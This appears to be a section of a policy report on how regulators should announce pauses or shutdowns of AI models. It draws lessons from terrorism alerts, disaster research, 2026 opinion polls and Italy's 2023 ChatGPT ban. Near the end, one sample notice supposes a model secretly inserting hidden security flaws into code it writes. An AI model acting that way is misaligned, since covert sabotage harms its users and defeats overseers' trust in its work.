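In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of a terrorist attack, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The government set the level for airports at orange in August 2006 and kept it there until it dropped the system in 2011.

People learned almost nothing from the colours of the US terrorism alert system about where an attack might happen or what to do about it. A traveller who saw the orange sign in 2010 learned no more than one who saw it in 2007. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 concluded that the public was at best indifferent to it.

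Raising the level did have one effect that the reassurance theory predicts. The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that President George W. Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three points, on average, in the week after a federal terror warning. This increase gave officials a political reason to issue warnings. Tom Ridge, the first Homeland Security Secretary, later wrote that he had refused when colleagues pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 election.

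The replacement system was much stricter. An alert had to describe the threat, recommend steps and carry an expiry date. Officials issued none in the first four years, and in December 2015 they added a milder notice, called a bulletin, for threats too vague for an alert. The strict standard kept alerts meaningful but left officials no way to mention lesser dangers. An AI agency would probably need a similar notice for risks that don't justify a shutdown.

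### Reasons, instructions and an end

People in these cases received very different amounts of information.

| Intervention | Reason given | What people could do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson pause | Rare blood clots | Watch for symptoms or take another vaccine | Officials expected a matter of days |
| Tornado warning | Tornado seen or likely nearby | Take shelter | Usually within an hour |
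| Colour-coded alert | Seldom specific | Stay vigilant | No date |
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | Unspecified security concern | Use the company's older models | "Until further notice" |

The colour-coded terrorism alerts gave people the least to act on, and people became indifferent to them. Tornado warnings are often wrong, yet many people still respond to them, probably because sheltering is easy and the warnings soon end. Four cases cannot prove that people responded differently because of the information they were given, since a tornado is also a much more immediate danger than a terrorist attack somewhere in the country.

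When officials leave these gaps, other people fill them with speculation. In *US Commerce Department effectively shuts down Anthropic's latest models*, Marcus collected theories about the June order within hours, including that the government wanted shares in Anthropic and that the affair was a publicity stunt to help the company go public. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi reported that traders on prediction markets saw a 12 per cent chance that Fable 5 would be back by 19 June and a 55 per cent chance by 1 July, the day it returned.

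### Whether people panic

Officials sometimes hold back information because they fear mass panic. Sociologists have studied disasters since the 1950s and found that people rarely panic, in the sense of fleeing wildly with no thought for others. People more often look for information, help those near them and take too long to leave.

After the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, for example, federal investigators estimated that more than 99 per cent of the people below the floors that the planes hit had got out alive. Many spent several minutes collecting their things or making phone calls before they left. Survivors described crowded stairs but mostly calm and considerate behaviour.

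People can still react far more strongly than officials want. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles, a few thousand people, to leave. Around 140,000 people within 15 miles left, but not in a panic. Officials and the plant's owner had contradicted each other for days, and many of those who left cited the confusing information as one reason.

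Fear of panic is a poor reason to hide why a model has gone offline. The more realistic risk is that sensible people take unnecessary precautions, such as dropping every model from the same developer when officials are worried about a single function. A precise explanation should make that less likely.

### What the polls of 2026 measured

Large majorities of Americans say they want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous AI system. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 86 per cent agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". The institute favours stronger regulation of AI, and the statement was easy to agree with because it left out any cost, who would use the switch, and when.

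Support was lower when the questions included objections. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the questions' full wording, 65 per cent supported a formal safety review before release after reading that it could create red tape. Another question was close to a choice between routine and emergency powers. Respondents preferred a formal review before release to a lighter approach in which the government "would step in mainly after problems occur", by 68 to 20 per cent. But the lighter approach also left most testing to the companies, so some respondents may have been rejecting that instead.

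Support for a temporary ban on more powerful systems depended heavily on the alternative. The ban won by 63 to 17 per cent when the alternative was no regulation but lost by 66 to 21 when it was compulsory safety measures, so a politician could quote either result as the public's view of a pause.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. It found that 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". This wording assumes that the officials' finding is sound, which was what people disputed in June.

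A week into the shutdown, Verasight also asked Americans whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation. People who had not followed the news probably felt neither alarmed nor reassured.

Support may also depend on what officials use an emergency power for. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It found that 35 per cent supported using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, and 45 per cent opposed it. The question was about making a company drop its limits, so the result doesn't contradict the support for stopping an unsafe model. ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies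 and usually opposes heavy regulation.

These polls cannot show whether the June order made people more afraid, because they asked different questions before and after it. An Economist/YouGov poll (2026) conducted from 13 to 15 June found that 68 per cent of adults thought the government needed to regulate AI, but one order would hardly change the answers to such a general question. Fear had also been growing before June. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier.

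By September, people were debating whether to slow the whole industry. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13 to 15 September, just after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. The same poll found similar support for a pause in five other countries, from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Respondents chose between pausing to reduce risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing for further benefits. Neither option included losing a model that people already use.

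People who want AI to develop more slowly do not necessarily want it to stop. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll, found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because people thought the country needed it to compete.

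The same poll found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. If the public reacts to AI pauses as it did to the vaccine pause, this distrust is a serious problem, because people who already doubt officials would tend to lose confidence when those officials act. An agency that people see as independent of the president might do better.

### Who loses a service

A shutdown hurts some people much more than others, but a poll counts everyone's opinion equally. In Verasight's poll, about 3 per cent of adults said Claude was the AI tool they used most, and about 27 per cent said ChatGPT. A similar order against OpenAI's models could have interrupted the main AI tool of roughly ten times as many people, and the public might have taken much more notice.

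People also rely on models for different things. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 28 per cent of Americans had used AI to write something for them, 20 per cent for medical advice and 5 per cent for companionship, while 27 per cent had never used AI. Somebody who wants help with a letter can easily switch to a rival model, but somebody who uses a model for companionship will find it harder to replace. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

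Surveys of personal use miss people who depend on a model without knowing it. The clients of a law firm that used Legion's tools may never have heard of Fable 5. The security adviser Camille Stewart Gloster, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that before the June order, many companies were using the preview version of Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems. Stopping that work could leave flaws in software that millions of people use.

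The best measurement of how a sudden shutdown affects users comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries, studying more than 8,000 people. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered. At the same time, more Italians began using tools to bypass internet blocks.

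Those programmers each lost the equivalent of about one working day, which matters but is not a disaster. The loss might be larger now, because firms have built models into their products and not every worker can arrange a substitute in two days. The Italian case also shows a weakness of national shutdowns. If people can reach a dangerous model through a foreign connection, the order inconveniences users who comply more than those determined to get around it.

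Advance notice would have let the Italian programmers find a substitute before they lost access. A pause before release would not have interrupted their work, as long as the old model stayed available.

### Two sample notices

An agency that begins a routine review could publish this:

> Model A begins its standard 30-day review today. Every new frontier model gets this review before release, whether or not we suspect a problem, so you do not need to do anything. We will publish the result by 31 March.

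If it later finds a serious fault in the released model, it could publish this:

> At noon today we ordered the developer of Model A to switch off the model's coding tools, because our tests confirmed that the model has been adding hidden security flaws to some programs. We do not yet know how many programs contain the flaws. If you have used Model A to write code since 1 May, you should check that code with the free tool on our website. The order ends on 14 June unless we renew it, and we will publish an update by 6 p.m. tomorrow.

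The routine notice should use the same words for every model. The phrase "whether or not we suspect a problem" remains true even if officials privately have doubts about a particular model. If they usually wrote "we have no concerns about this model", they would have to leave that sentence out when they did have concerns, and people would soon learn to treat its absence as a warning.

The emergency notice has to be specific because people are asked to act on it. It names the faulty function, so a company that uses Model A only to translate documents can keep doing so. The agency also states what it doesn't know, which protects its credibility if officials later find thousands of flawed programs.

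The dates also serve different purposes. The agency controls the timetable of a routine review, so it can promise a date for the result. In an emergency it cannot know how long a repair will take, so it promises a date for an update and sets an expiry date, by which it must decide again.

*American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by thezvi, reproduces the June notice in which Anthropic told its customers that it had to "abruptly disable" both models. Customers could not tell whether they needed to check anything they had already made with Fable 5. If officials were worried only that attackers might misuse the model, the notice could have helped by adding, "You do not need to change anything you have made with it."
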